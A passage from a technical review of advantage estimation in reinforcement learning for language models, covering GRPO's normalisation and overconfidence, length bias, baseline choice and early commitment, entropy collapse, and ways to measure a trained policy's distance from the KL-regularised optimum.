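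A short calculation explains why GRPO went to the extremes. All the predictions in a group face the same random outcome. Suppose they cluster around q with a small spread δ, and the true probability of yes is p. After a yes, the reward rises with the prediction at a rate of 1/q, and the standard deviation of the group's rewards is δ/q. Dividing one by the other leaves a slope of 1/δ. After a no, the same calculation gives −1/δ. The average slope is therefore

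(2p − 1)/δ

Without the division, the slope is p/q − (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero when q equals p. With the division, the slope no longer depends on q, so GRPO pushes the prediction upwards whenever yes is more likely than no, even if the prediction is already too high. The division gives every outcome the same influence, however badly the model predicted it, which removes the heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The same calculation works for other smooth rewards that favour honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in the estimated advantages for a reward based on squared error, but did not train a model on it.

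Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored calibration in both tasks, which is the clearest evidence that an advantage estimator can change the policy that training settles on. Slow convergence can't explain the result, because GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training in the gene experiment. A test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 50 per cent as a yes, all four methods scored 0.75 on the artificial task and 0.67 or 0.68 on the genes.

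This mechanism produces overconfidence only when the whole group shares a random outcome. A typical reward model gives each response a fixed score, so ordinary RLHF should not produce overconfidence in this way. If the scores had independent noise, as they might with an inconsistent judge, the noise would mainly increase the standard deviation and raise the effective β.

### More weight on hard and easy questions

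The best-known objection to the division is that it gives too much weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, because their rewards vary least. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They removed both this division and a second one, by response length, and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

For rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. A prompt with p = 0.01 has five times the weight of one with p = 0.5. In practice the effect is much smaller, because a small group for such a prompt usually contains no successes and contributes nothing to the gradient. With groups of eight, the formula for the advantage gap gives a relative weight of only 1.41 at p = 0.01 and 1.25 at p = 0.1.

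*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also found a modest difference in a simulation that trained 6,000 separate one-parameter policies, one per prompt, with starting success rates from a real mathematics dataset and groups of eight. Prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 received 17.0 per cent of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO. GRPO also moved relatively faster on hard prompts and brought the initially hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99. Because no two prompts shared a parameter, the simulation shows a difference in speed but not what happens when prompts compete.

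*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO also has a difficulty bias, since its objective still weights each question by p(1−p). But that factor is part of the true gradient of the average success rate, because a small change in the policy changes the success rate most on questions where success is uncertain. It is therefore not an error in the advantages, though one may prefer an objective that favours hard questions.

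With large groups and no KL penalty, GRPO in effect maximises the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the sum of p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 per cent then counts as much as raising another's from 50 to 54 per cent. The two objectives lead to different policies only if the network has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

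Mroueh defends this weighting. When p is 0.1, a success receives an advantage of 3 and a failure −0.33, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. When p is 0.9, a success receives 0.33 and a failure −3, so training concentrates on the remaining failures. The weighting could speed up learning on hard problems, where correct solutions are valuable because they are rare.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rare success might also be a lucky guess. One correct answer among 16 receives an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while a correct answer in an evenly divided group receives 1. On a four-option question, random guessing would produce four correct answers among 16 on average, so a lone success is poor evidence of reasoning. The paper uses the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the advantage that comes from guessing.

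They also point out that guessing is possible on many questions without listed options. In a set of about 7,500 MATH problems, 56 per cent have answers in a limited range, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. Always answering "2" would score 2.69 per cent. The ten most common answers cover 20.6 per cent of the problems. The paper gives this figure as the score from choosing among those ten at random, but such a policy would score only about 2 per cent. The typical chance of a lucky guess on these problems is therefore small.

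Even on multiple-choice questions, the large advantage does not favour guesses over reasoning. With fresh responses, it changes only the weight of the whole prompt, so correct guesses and correct reasoning keep the relative influence they have in the true gradient. At G = 16, dividing by the standard deviation weights a very hard prompt at most about twice as heavily as a prompt with p = 0.5. The underlying problem is that a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct solution, and perfect advantages would not change that.

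Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response in a mixed group the same advantage and scales the penalties on wrong ones so that the positive and negative advantages balance. For large groups, this multiplies a prompt's gradient by roughly 1/(1−p), which favours easy questions. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks, with a different set for each model size.

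| Method | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.04 | 41.59 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 42.51 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 42.80 |
| RLOO | 34.75 | 43.05 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 43.78 |

SignBalance did best, but the comparison gives little support to the explanation. GRPO gives a lone success 3.87 times the advantage of a success in a balanced group. Dr. GRPO reduces this ratio to 1.88, yet it did no better than GRPO. SignBalance may have done best because it weights prompts in a way that suits these tests. Some benchmarks are also small. The SAT mathematics scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the 6-point gain there may represent only four questions.

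### Dividing by response length

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's advantage by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. This bias could explain part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

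"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with each. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, but that figure reflects the whole training recipe and doesn't measure the effect of either of Dr. GRPO's changes to GRPO.

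*RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains the bias the same way and adds a comparison using supervised training. A model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, which suggests that the treatment of wrong answers is an important cause.

Dividing by response length also undermines the proof that an inaccurate baseline is harmless, because each token can affect the response's length, which changes how much the baseline contributes. In early 2025, Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided by length. In such implementations, critic error can therefore change where training ends up, even with λ = 1.

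For a tabular policy that chooses whole responses, the shift is easy to calculate. Suppose the critic always overestimates the value by e, the KL penalty is part of the return, and the code divides each response's advantage by its length L. The expected update is zero when

log(π/π_ref) = (r + e·L/L̄)/β + constant

where L̄ is the trained policy's average length. The policy settles as if the reward included a bonus for length. With e = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a response of twice the average length gains a factor of 7.4 in its odds against one of average length. A critic that underestimates the value favours short responses in the same way. Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, removes this effect, and Dr. GRPO does exactly that.

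### Scaling across the whole batch

The other argument for normalisation is stability. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the typical advantage in any mixed group about 1 in size, so the same learning rate can work with rewards on very different scales. Mroueh notes that many PPO implementations rely on normalised advantages for stable training, but Liu and colleagues point out that researchers usually normalise across an entire batch. Experience with PPO therefore supports controlling the overall scale but gives little reason to use a different divisor for each prompt.

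If a batch has equal numbers of prompts at p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, and rewards are centred separately for each prompt, the standard deviation over the batch is 0.41. Dividing by it gives both kinds of prompt an effective β of 0.41 times the nominal value, whereas dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation would give factors of 0.5 and 0.3. The batch-wide divisor preserves the relative weights of the prompts and the relative sizes of their reward gaps. In a large batch it hardly depends on any one response, so it adds almost no bias. Bereket and Leskovec did not test this divisor, but it would also have prevented the overconfidence in the calibration experiment, which came from using different divisors after a yes and a no.

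The effective β can still drift, because the batch's standard deviation changes as the policy improves. If the success rate on every prompt rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the divisor falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the effective β falls with it if the KL penalty is applied separately. A fixed divisor, measured once before training, would keep the penalty weight constant. Subtracting the KL penalty before scaling also works, since a batch-wide divisor then changes only the step size.

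## Unbiased estimates that can still end at different policies

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update and therefore the policy where training ends. Even when an estimator's average update is exactly right, some runs can still end at the wrong policy. The zero-advantage test covers only averages, but a real run follows one sequence of samples, and each update changes which responses the next batch will contain.

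### Reinforcing whatever was sampled

Chung and colleagues showed this with a three-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy makes a single choice among three actions ("arms"). The arms had fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with only a 0.6 per cent chance of choosing the best arm. They trained it by natural gradient on sampled actions, comparing four baselines. None of the baselines depended on the sampled arm, so all four gave the same average update.

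Four baselines were compared, with 15 runs each. The first minimised the variance of the updates. The second and third were the first shifted down and up by one half. These two give equally noisy updates because the variance depends on the square of the shift. The fourth was the policy's true value.

| Baseline | Variance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-variance, minus ½ | higher | some runs settle on the 0.7 arm |
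| Minimum-variance | lowest | some runs settle on the 0.7 arm |
| Minimum-variance, plus ½ | same as minus ½ | every run heads for the best arm |
| True value | above the minimum | every run heads for the best arm, sometimes slowly |

The natural gradient changes the sampled arm's logit by the step size times (reward − baseline)/probability. If the baseline is below an arm's reward, sampling that arm raises its probability, even when a better arm exists. The policy then samples it more often and reinforces it again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat the arm it just sampled.

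Another experiment used a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so sampling either arm reinforced it. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5, 14 and 22 per cent got stuck on the worse arm as the step size increased.

These runs fail even though the average update is always towards the better arm. Let p be that arm's probability and α the step size. Sampling the better arm raises its log-odds by 2α/p, and sampling the worse arm lowers them by α/(1−p), so the average change is +α at every policy. When p is 0.001, however, that average consists of a jump of 2,000α about once in a thousand samples and small decreases the rest of the time. If p shrinks quickly enough, a run may never sample the better arm. With p starting at 0.1 and α = 0.1, the probability of this is about 34 per cent.

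### When the least noisy baseline fails

Chung and colleagues prove that in the three-armed bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy at any step size, while a noisier baseline reaches the best arm with probability 1. If the policy chooses the arm with reward 0.7 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.5, so every sample of the 0.7 arm reinforces it.

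A baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this. Sampling the best arm raises its probability, and sampling either of the others lowers that arm's probability, so every update makes the best arm more likely, although the sizes of the updates vary more. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two highest rewards are.

Another remedy is to sample from a policy that keeps trying every action, and correct for the different sampling policy with importance weights. Chung and colleagues prove that this works with any bounded baseline if the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of steps. The remedy is hard to apply to language models because they have an enormous number of possible responses and importance weights for whole responses are very noisy.

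### Why a value baseline restores convergence

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) uses the committal rate to explain why the true value works as a baseline. This rate measures how quickly an algorithm shifts probability away from the other actions if, by bad luck, it samples the same action a every time. It is the largest power κ for which the total probability of the other actions, 1 − π_t(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ.

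The boundary lies at κ = 1, where the remaining probability shrinks as 1/t. At that rate, the policy is certain to sample another action eventually, because the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. If the probability shrinks faster, for example as 1/t², there is a positive chance that the policy never samples another action.

With positive rewards and no baseline, each natural gradient update increases the sampled action's logit by at least a fixed amount. The remaining probability shrinks exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. With the true value as the baseline, the committal rate is exactly 1. As the policy becomes nearly certain to choose one action, the policy's value approaches that action's reward, and the advantage shrinks towards zero.

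Suppose the repeated action has a reward of 0.7, the other actions have a reward of 0 and start with a total probability of 0.1, and the step size is 0.1. After 10,000 consecutive samples of the repeated action, the total probability of the others is still about 1 in 700 with the value baseline, but below 10⁻³⁰⁰ with no baseline.

Mei and colleagues show that, with or without the value baseline, the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit as the policy approaches a deterministic one, so lower variance can't explain why the baseline helps. They prove that with the baseline, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, and the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. If the rewards are noisy, the proof also requires the step size to shrink.

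Even when a policy is guaranteed to converge to the best action, it can take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which had a mean reward of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best. The policy took about 8 million iterations to move away from the second-best action.

The theorem assumes exact values, and whether it extends to estimated baselines is an open question. A group average protects in a similar way, because a group whose responses all earn the same reward produces no update. A critic that always underestimates the value by 0.1 lacks this protection. Even when the policy is almost deterministic, each sampled response still appears to have an advantage of 0.1, so the committal rate for the natural gradient is infinite again. With λ = 1, this error doesn't change the average update,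 but it can change which policy a run ends at.

### What a KL penalty changes

With β above 0 and a tabular policy, the objective has a single maximum, π*, and no lower local maximum where exact gradient ascent could stop. A run that estimates the gradient from samples can still get stuck, because training usually computes the KL penalty only on sampled responses.

In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.5, suppose the policy now gives B almost every time. B's regularised return is then about −0.11. With a baseline of −1, B's estimated advantage is still 0.89, so each sample of B makes A even less likely under the natural gradient. A's regularised return is now very high, but this affects the update only if the policy samples A.

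A penalty computed over both responses would pull the policy back at every step, whichever response it sampled. In this example, the penalty would keep A's probability above about 3 per cent, however often the policy sampled B. At β = 0.05, this lower limit would be only about 5 in 10 billion.

The ordinary gradient creates a different problem. Let θ be the log-odds of A, p its probability and θ* the optimal log-odds. The average change in θ per step is

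η·β·p(1−p)·(θ* − θ)

As A becomes rarer, the pull towards the optimum, θ* − θ, grows only logarithmically, while the factor p shrinks in direct proportion. The table shows how many steps exact average updates take to bring A's probability back to 0.5, with β = 0.5 and η = 0.02.

| Starting probability of A | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,000 steps | 210 steps |
| 0.0001 | 116,000 steps | 280 steps |
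| 0.000001 | 7.5 million steps | 310 steps |

A training run of a few thousand steps would end long before the recovery in the last two rows. The return would look flat and the samples would hardly change, as they would if training had converged to a shifted endpoint.

Shared weights can cause a similar delay without any sampling noise. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a small policy that should choose different actions in two situations, one of which is more common in training. Even when trained with the exact average gradient, the policy can spend a long time choosing the action suited to the more common situation in both. It eventually learns to distinguish them, so the collapse is temporary.

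### Choosing among equally good policies

Many training runs for reasoning have no KL penalty, so any policy that gives only the highest-scoring responses is optimal. Arnal and colleagues note that these policies are the stable points of training on fresh responses, whatever the baseline.

The exact natural gradient would preserve the original proportions of the correct solutions, but sampled updates let them drift. Suppose the policy always solves a problem, using two correct solutions equally often, but the baseline is too low by 0.5. Each update then makes the sampled solution more likely. These changes cancel on average, but after 1,600 single-response updates by ordinary gradient with a step size of 0.1, the log-odds between the solutions will typically have moved by about 0.9. One of the two solutions, determined by chance, is then about 2.5 times as common as the other.

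A baseline that is too high by 0.5 would initially cause about as much drift, while an exact baseline would cause none. Unbiased errors can therefore reduce the variety of solutions without lowering accuracy, and if there is no KL penalty, nothing in the objective restores that variety.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Researchers often measure the variety of a policy's outputs by its entropy, the average uncertainty in its choice of the next token. In entropy collapse, this uncertainty falls close to zero early in training. A more direct measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

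The sign of the advantages strongly affects entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed most severely when training used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and stayed high when training used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Committal behaviour would produce this pattern.

The average gradient for a single prompt can't explain the difference, because with rewards of 0 and 1 and fresh responses, successes and failures contribute to that average in the same direction. Prompt weighting, sampling noise, reused responses and clipping could all contribute to the difference.

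*Don't Let Gains FADE* rescaled the advantages of failed responses while training models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on programming problems. Giving failures less weight made entropy collapse quickly. Giving them more weight kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but the reward later declined and pass@100 fell. The changes to the network's output weights also became concentrated in a single direction. Across methods, entropy did not correlate with pass@100, so high entropy is poor evidence that a model has kept a variety of correct solutions.

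Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the baseline more closely in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. They replaced the group average with a quantile of the group's rewards and kept the other training settings the same. For rewards of 0 and 1, their default baseline is 0 when at most 60 per cent of the group succeeds and 1 otherwise. On harder prompts, training therefore only reinforces successes, and on easier prompts it only suppresses failures.

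One experiment compared the usual average-reward baseline with a quantile baseline in DAPO, a GRPO variant that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in token probabilities before clipping. With the average, the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model surged early in training, and accuracy later stopped improving. The quantile baseline kept entropy stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7 to 48.2 per cent. Pass@16 barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.6, so the model solved about the same range of problems more reliably.

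Wu and colleagues argue that the choice of baseline controls the change in entropy, but their proof omits the part of the softmax gradient that lowers the probabilities of all other responses when one is reinforced. With this part included, the average one-step change in entropy is the same for every baseline, as long as the responses are sampled from the current policy. In large groups, the quantile baseline also gives the same gap between the advantages of successes and failures as GRPO, so the average update is the same.

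The measured effect must therefore depend on something else in training, and clipping is one likely candidate. With a loose upper clipping limit, removing the negative advantages on harder prompts gave almost the full benefit, whereas with a tighter limit, removing the positive advantages on easier prompts mattered more.

In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) made smaller changes to the baseline. For each mathematics problem, the model proposed solution strategies, then wrote eight responses with each of four of them. The standard method used the average reward of all 32 responses as the baseline. The modified versions moved each strategy's baseline 30 per cent of the way towards that strategy's own average reward, or the same distance away from it. If the loss treats the strategy as part of the prompt, these shifts have almost no effect on the average gradient for fresh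 responses.

Moving the baseline away from the strategy's average gave the larger gains. For Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@16 from 65.6 to 69.1 on AIME 2024 and from 32.5 to 36.3 on HMMT 2025. With a 70 per cent shift, however, the HMMT score fell to 26.0. Shifts of 30, 50 and 70 per cent towards the strategy's average gave AIME 2024 scores of 66.4, 64.3 and 65.8. This irregular pattern suggests that differences between runs could explain some of the gains. Ordinary GRPO without strategies scored 66.8 on AIME 2024, so much of the improvement only recovered what strategy-based sampling had lost.

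Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the baseline. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, while clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), entropy collapsed under DAPO but rose rapidly once numerical precision problems were fixed. The paper concludes that some reported collapses may have been numerical artefacts.

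### From bandits to language models

None of these language-model experiments compares baselines that produce equally noisy gradients, which was the key control in the bandit study. Chung and colleagues extended that study to a simulated grid of four rooms, where an agent had to pass goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 to reach one worth 1. Low baselines again made the policy commit early, and the lowest baseline left the agent unable to reach any goal. But this experiment used exact action values and a separate natural gradient for each position, neither of which is available for a language model.

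Language models usually train on the ordinary gradient, which shrinks as the policy becomes certain. Chung and colleagues prove that this gradient eventually finds the better arm of a two-armed bandit, although in their experiments it could remain stuck when the baseline was negative. The lasting lock-in that occurs with the natural gradient may therefore appear in language models only as a very slow recovery.

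Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size to the gradients, complicate the comparison further. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks whose reward drops to zero when the policy crosses a threshold. A baseline made training much more stable with plain gradient steps and a low learning rate, but it made much less difference with adaptive step sizes. Most language-model training uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

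Larger batches help only with responses that are not too rare. In the two-armed bandit with a baseline of −1 and a step size of 0.1, suppose the better arm has an initial probability of 10 per cent. Averaging each update over eight samples then reduces the chance of never finding that arm from 34 per cent to about 1 in 5,500. If the initial probability is 0.1 per cent, the chance of never finding it is still 92 per cent. A long correct solution to a hard problem can easily be that rare.

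*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives the same explanation for language models: if training never samples the optimal responses, it can over-reinforce the best ones it has sampled. The standard remedy in other areas of reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy's outputs, but it has brought little gain in language models. This is only weak evidence against lock-in, because with a large vocabulary the bonus also encourages many useless tokens.

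Raising the baseline to prevent early commitment could backfire when training reuses old responses, as in the collapse that Arnal and colleagues observed. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that negative advantages keep lowering the probability of old failures even after the current policy has stopped producing them, which can eventually make the model's output degenerate. A low baseline therefore helps preserve variety when training uses old responses, although it encourages early commitment when the responses are fresh.

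## Measuring how far a trained policy is from the tilted optimum

A policy that has stopped improving may be at π*, at a shifted endpoint or partway through a very slow recovery. Its reward curve looks flat in all three cases, but its distance from π* differs. For one prompt, the shortfall identity gives this distance as

KL(π‖π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

To estimate J, we can sample responses from the trained policy and average their regularised returns. Dividing by β to get the KL magnifies any error in this average. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error for rewards between 0 and 1 when the code clips log(π/π_ref) to a fixed range. With 1,000 fixed prompts, eight responses to each, β = 0.05 and a range of ±10, the bound is about 0.03 at 95 per cent confidence, which becomes 0.6 in the KL after dividing by β. The other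 term in the KL, log Z, is usually much harder to estimate.

### Estimating log Z from reference samples

The obvious way to estimate Z is to average exp(r/β) over N responses from the reference policy. This estimate is unbiased, but its logarithm tends to be too low because the logarithm is concave. The policy then looks closer to π* than it is, and the estimated distance can be negative.

At small β, a few rare responses contribute almost all of Z. Suppose rewards under π_ref follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.2. Half of Z comes from responses more than five standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 3.5 million scores that high. Brantley and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, β times the estimated log Z approaches the highest reward in the sample. With rewards of 0 and 1, the highest reward shows only whether any of the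 N sampled responses succeeded.

For example, if the reference policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and β = 0.05, the true log Z is 15.4. With eight samples, there is a 92 per cent chance that all fail, which gives an estimate of 0. If exactly one succeeds, the estimate is 17.9. About 10,000 samples would reduce the typical error to 0.1.

A*-PO, the regression method that Brantley and colleagues propose, needs an estimate of β·log Z for every training prompt. They prove a bound on its error for rewards of 0 and 1. In terms of log Z, the error is at most a constant times

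min(exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v)·√(log(M/δ)/N)

Here v is the reference policy's lowest success rate on any prompt, M is the number of prompts, and δ controls the probability that the bound fails. At β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million, but 1/v is at most 20 if the reference policy solves every prompt at least 5 per cent of the time. The bound therefore suggests that a small β does little harm.

However, the 1/v part holds only if N is large enough. The proof relies on the success rate never falling below v, but the observed rate in a small sample can be lower. If all N responses fail, the estimate of log Z is 0 at any β, while the true value grows roughly as 1/β. With v = 0.05 and eight samples, all eight fail 66 per cent of the time on the hardest prompt. Brantley and colleagues use eight samples, but they estimate log Z at β = 0.5, where exp(1/β) − 1 is only 6.4 and the bound doesn't need the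 1/v part.

### Bounds from both sides

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a twist function to guide sampling towards promising responses, and bounds log Z from above and below. The twist function is a network that estimates the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of a partial response. An exact twist function would equal exp(V/β), where V is the value under π*, so it does the same job as a critic for π*.

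The algorithm builds K responses in parallel, repeating three steps for each token:

1. It extends every partial response by one token, for example by sampling from the reference policy reweighted by the twist function.
2. It weights each partial response by the ratio of its new twist value to its old one, and corrects for any difference between the sampling probabilities and π_ref.
3. It draws K partial responses from the current set in proportion to their weights, so promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

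At the last token, the true exp(r/β) replaces the twist value. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z, even if the twist function is inaccurate. Inaccuracy only makes the estimate noisier. The expected value of the estimate's logarithm is again a lower bound on log Z.

To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from π* among the K responses and keep it through every round. The average logarithm is then at least log Z. Since log Z lies between the two bounds, the gap between them limits how wrong the estimate can be. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

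One test of the method used a small story-writing model and a target that allowed only stories a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Finding one such story could take hundreds of thousands of samples from the original model, and the samples used for simple averaging usually included none. Sampling guided by the twist function gave tight bounds with far fewer samples.

The upper bound requires an exact sample from π*. Rejection sampling can provide one by drawing responses from π_ref and accepting each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, this is almost the same as sampling until a correct response appears, which takes about 100 attempts if the success rate is 1 per cent. A learned reward model may have no known maximum, and acceptance can be extremely rare at small β. Zhao and colleagues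 had no exact samples for their more sharply peaked targets, which correspond to β = 0.1 and 0.01, so they computed no upper bounds for them.

Exact samples also make it possible to measure the distance in the other direction, KL(π*‖π). This matters for detecting lost variety. For the earlier policy that drops half of π*'s responses, KL(π‖π*) is only 0.69, but KL(π*‖π) is infinite. The sum of the two distances doesn't require log Z at all:

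KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π) = (E_π*[R] − E_π[R])/β

where R is the regularised return, with the KL penalty computed from π. We can therefore calculate the sum by comparing the average returns of exact samples and the policy's own samples.

### Distances for trained policies

Zhao and colleagues measured both distances for policies trained by several methods on three tasks. The first two tasks were writing toxic stories of 20 tokens and one-star reviews of 10 tokens. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability, and β was 1. The third task was filling in 15 tokens before a given continuation. Each cell of the table lists KL(π‖π*) and then KL(π*‖π), averaged over five runs.

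| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

PPO minimises KL(π‖π*) and achieved the lowest value of it on the toxic stories. The other two methods minimise versions of the opposite divergence, KL(π*‖π), and both achieved lower values of it than PPO on every task. This would be expected if PPO gave too little probability to some of the responses that π* produces. On the third task, the other methods also learned from exact samples of π*, while PPO learned only from its own responses.

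We can learn little about PPO's critic from these results. On the toxic stories, the distributional policy gradient, which doesn't bootstrap from a critic, ended about as far from π* as PPO did, so much of PPO's distance there probably came from limited training or network capacity. PPO also took four gradient steps on each batch, which Zhao and colleagues didn't tune.

### Reward against KL

A more common test plots a policy's average reward against its KL divergence from π_ref. For a single prompt, a tilted policy has the smallest divergence of any policy with the same average reward, so varying β traces the best possible curve. Let π_c be the tilted policy whose average reward matches that of π. Then

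KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_c‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_c)

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π_c‖π*) + KL(π‖π_c)

The shared term, KL(π‖π_c), measures changes to the policy that have not increased its reward. It is also the part of the distance from π* that changing β alone cannot remove. For rewards of 0 and 1, the best curve depends only on the reference policy's success rate p and the trained policy's success rate q:

KL(π_c‖π_ref) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p))

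The earlier reference policy gives probabilities of 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to a common correct solution and 0.1 to a rare one. Suppose training with β = 0.5 changes these to 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. The trained policy's divergence from π_ref is 0.316, but a 70 per cent success rate requires only 0.184. The excess of 0.133 comes from nearly losing the rare solution. The policy's divergence from π* is 0.185, which consists of this excess and a further 0.052 from succeeding less often than π*.

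Plotting reward against KL can detect errors that move the policy outside the tilted family, but not a changed effective β or a tabular natural-gradient run that stopped before converging, because both leave the policy on the optimal reward-KL curve. Measuring KL(π‖π*) detects both, but telling them apart requires further training.

Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in their direct preference optimisation (DPO) paper. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They measured reward and KL every 100 steps across 22 runs with different settings. DPO, which fits the policy to preference pairs without estimating advantages, earned more reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

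The reward model can't explain the gap between DPO and the version of PPO that used the true reward. PPO evidently changed the policy in ways that increased the KL without a matching gain in reward. Critic error could cause this, but the experiment doesn't separate it from noise, clipping, a run with the ordinary gradient that stopped too early, or an effective β that varied between prompts. Variation in β would lower the average reward for a given average KL even if the policy belonged to the tilted family on every prompt.

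In 2025, Brantley and colleagues compared A*-PO with PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a program that checked the answers to assign the reward. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, followed by the KL divergence from the original model.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 / 0.151 | 65.8 / 0.111 | 74.4 / 0.133 |
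| GRPO | 58.0 / 0.091 | 66.0 / 0.102 | 73.2 / 0.172 |
| A*-PO | 57.8 / 0.069 | 66.2 / 0.082 | 76.2 / 0.078 |

A*-PO had the lowest KL at every model size, with similar or better accuracy. But the methods had different target policies, because A*-PO used a KL weight of 0.001, while PPO and GRPO used 0.0001 and added an entropy bonus. PPO also used λ = 1, so its critic served only as a baseline, and the comparison provides no evidence about bootstrapped critic error.

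### Plotting log-ratios against rewards

A plot for a single prompt can give more information about the cause. Sample a set of responses from π_ref before training, and after training plot log(π/π_ref) against r/β for each one. Choosing the responses in advance matters because samples from the trained policy would mostly omit the responses it has stopped producing. At π*, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Other patterns suggest different causes:

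| Cause | Pattern | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished natural gradient run | Straight line, slope below 1 | Slope rises towards 1 |
| Larger effective β | Straight line, slope below 1 | Slope settles below 1 |
| Smaller effective β | Straight line, slope above 1 | Slope settles above 1 |
| Unfinished ordinary gradient run | Scatter favouring responses common under π_ref | Scatter shrinks, perhaps very slowly |
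| Bootstrapped critic error | Scatter that follows the error | Scatter remains while the error does |
| GRPO's usual penalty | Curve that gets steeper as the reward rises | Curve remains |

With rewards of 0 and 1, the points have only two horizontal positions, so a line always passes through the average log-ratio at each. The useful test is the spread of log-ratios at each position. At π*, all correct responses to a prompt share one log-ratio, and all wrong responses share another.

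A constant advantage error of ε throughout a response moves that response's point up by ε/β. Multiplying a point's vertical distance from a line of slope 1 by β therefore gives the error that would explain the point, apart from a constant shared by all responses. To check whether the critic is responsible, we can measure its actual errors by sampling continuations from several positions in each response, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did, and subtracting the KL penalties from the continuations' rewards.

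A match between the scatter and the critic's errors would not prove that the critic caused the scatter, because an unusual response can be difficult for both the critic and the policy. A stronger test is to continue training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the original λ and once with λ = 1. If the scatter shrinks only with λ = 1, bootstrapping is the likely cause.

Several other problems can distort the plot:

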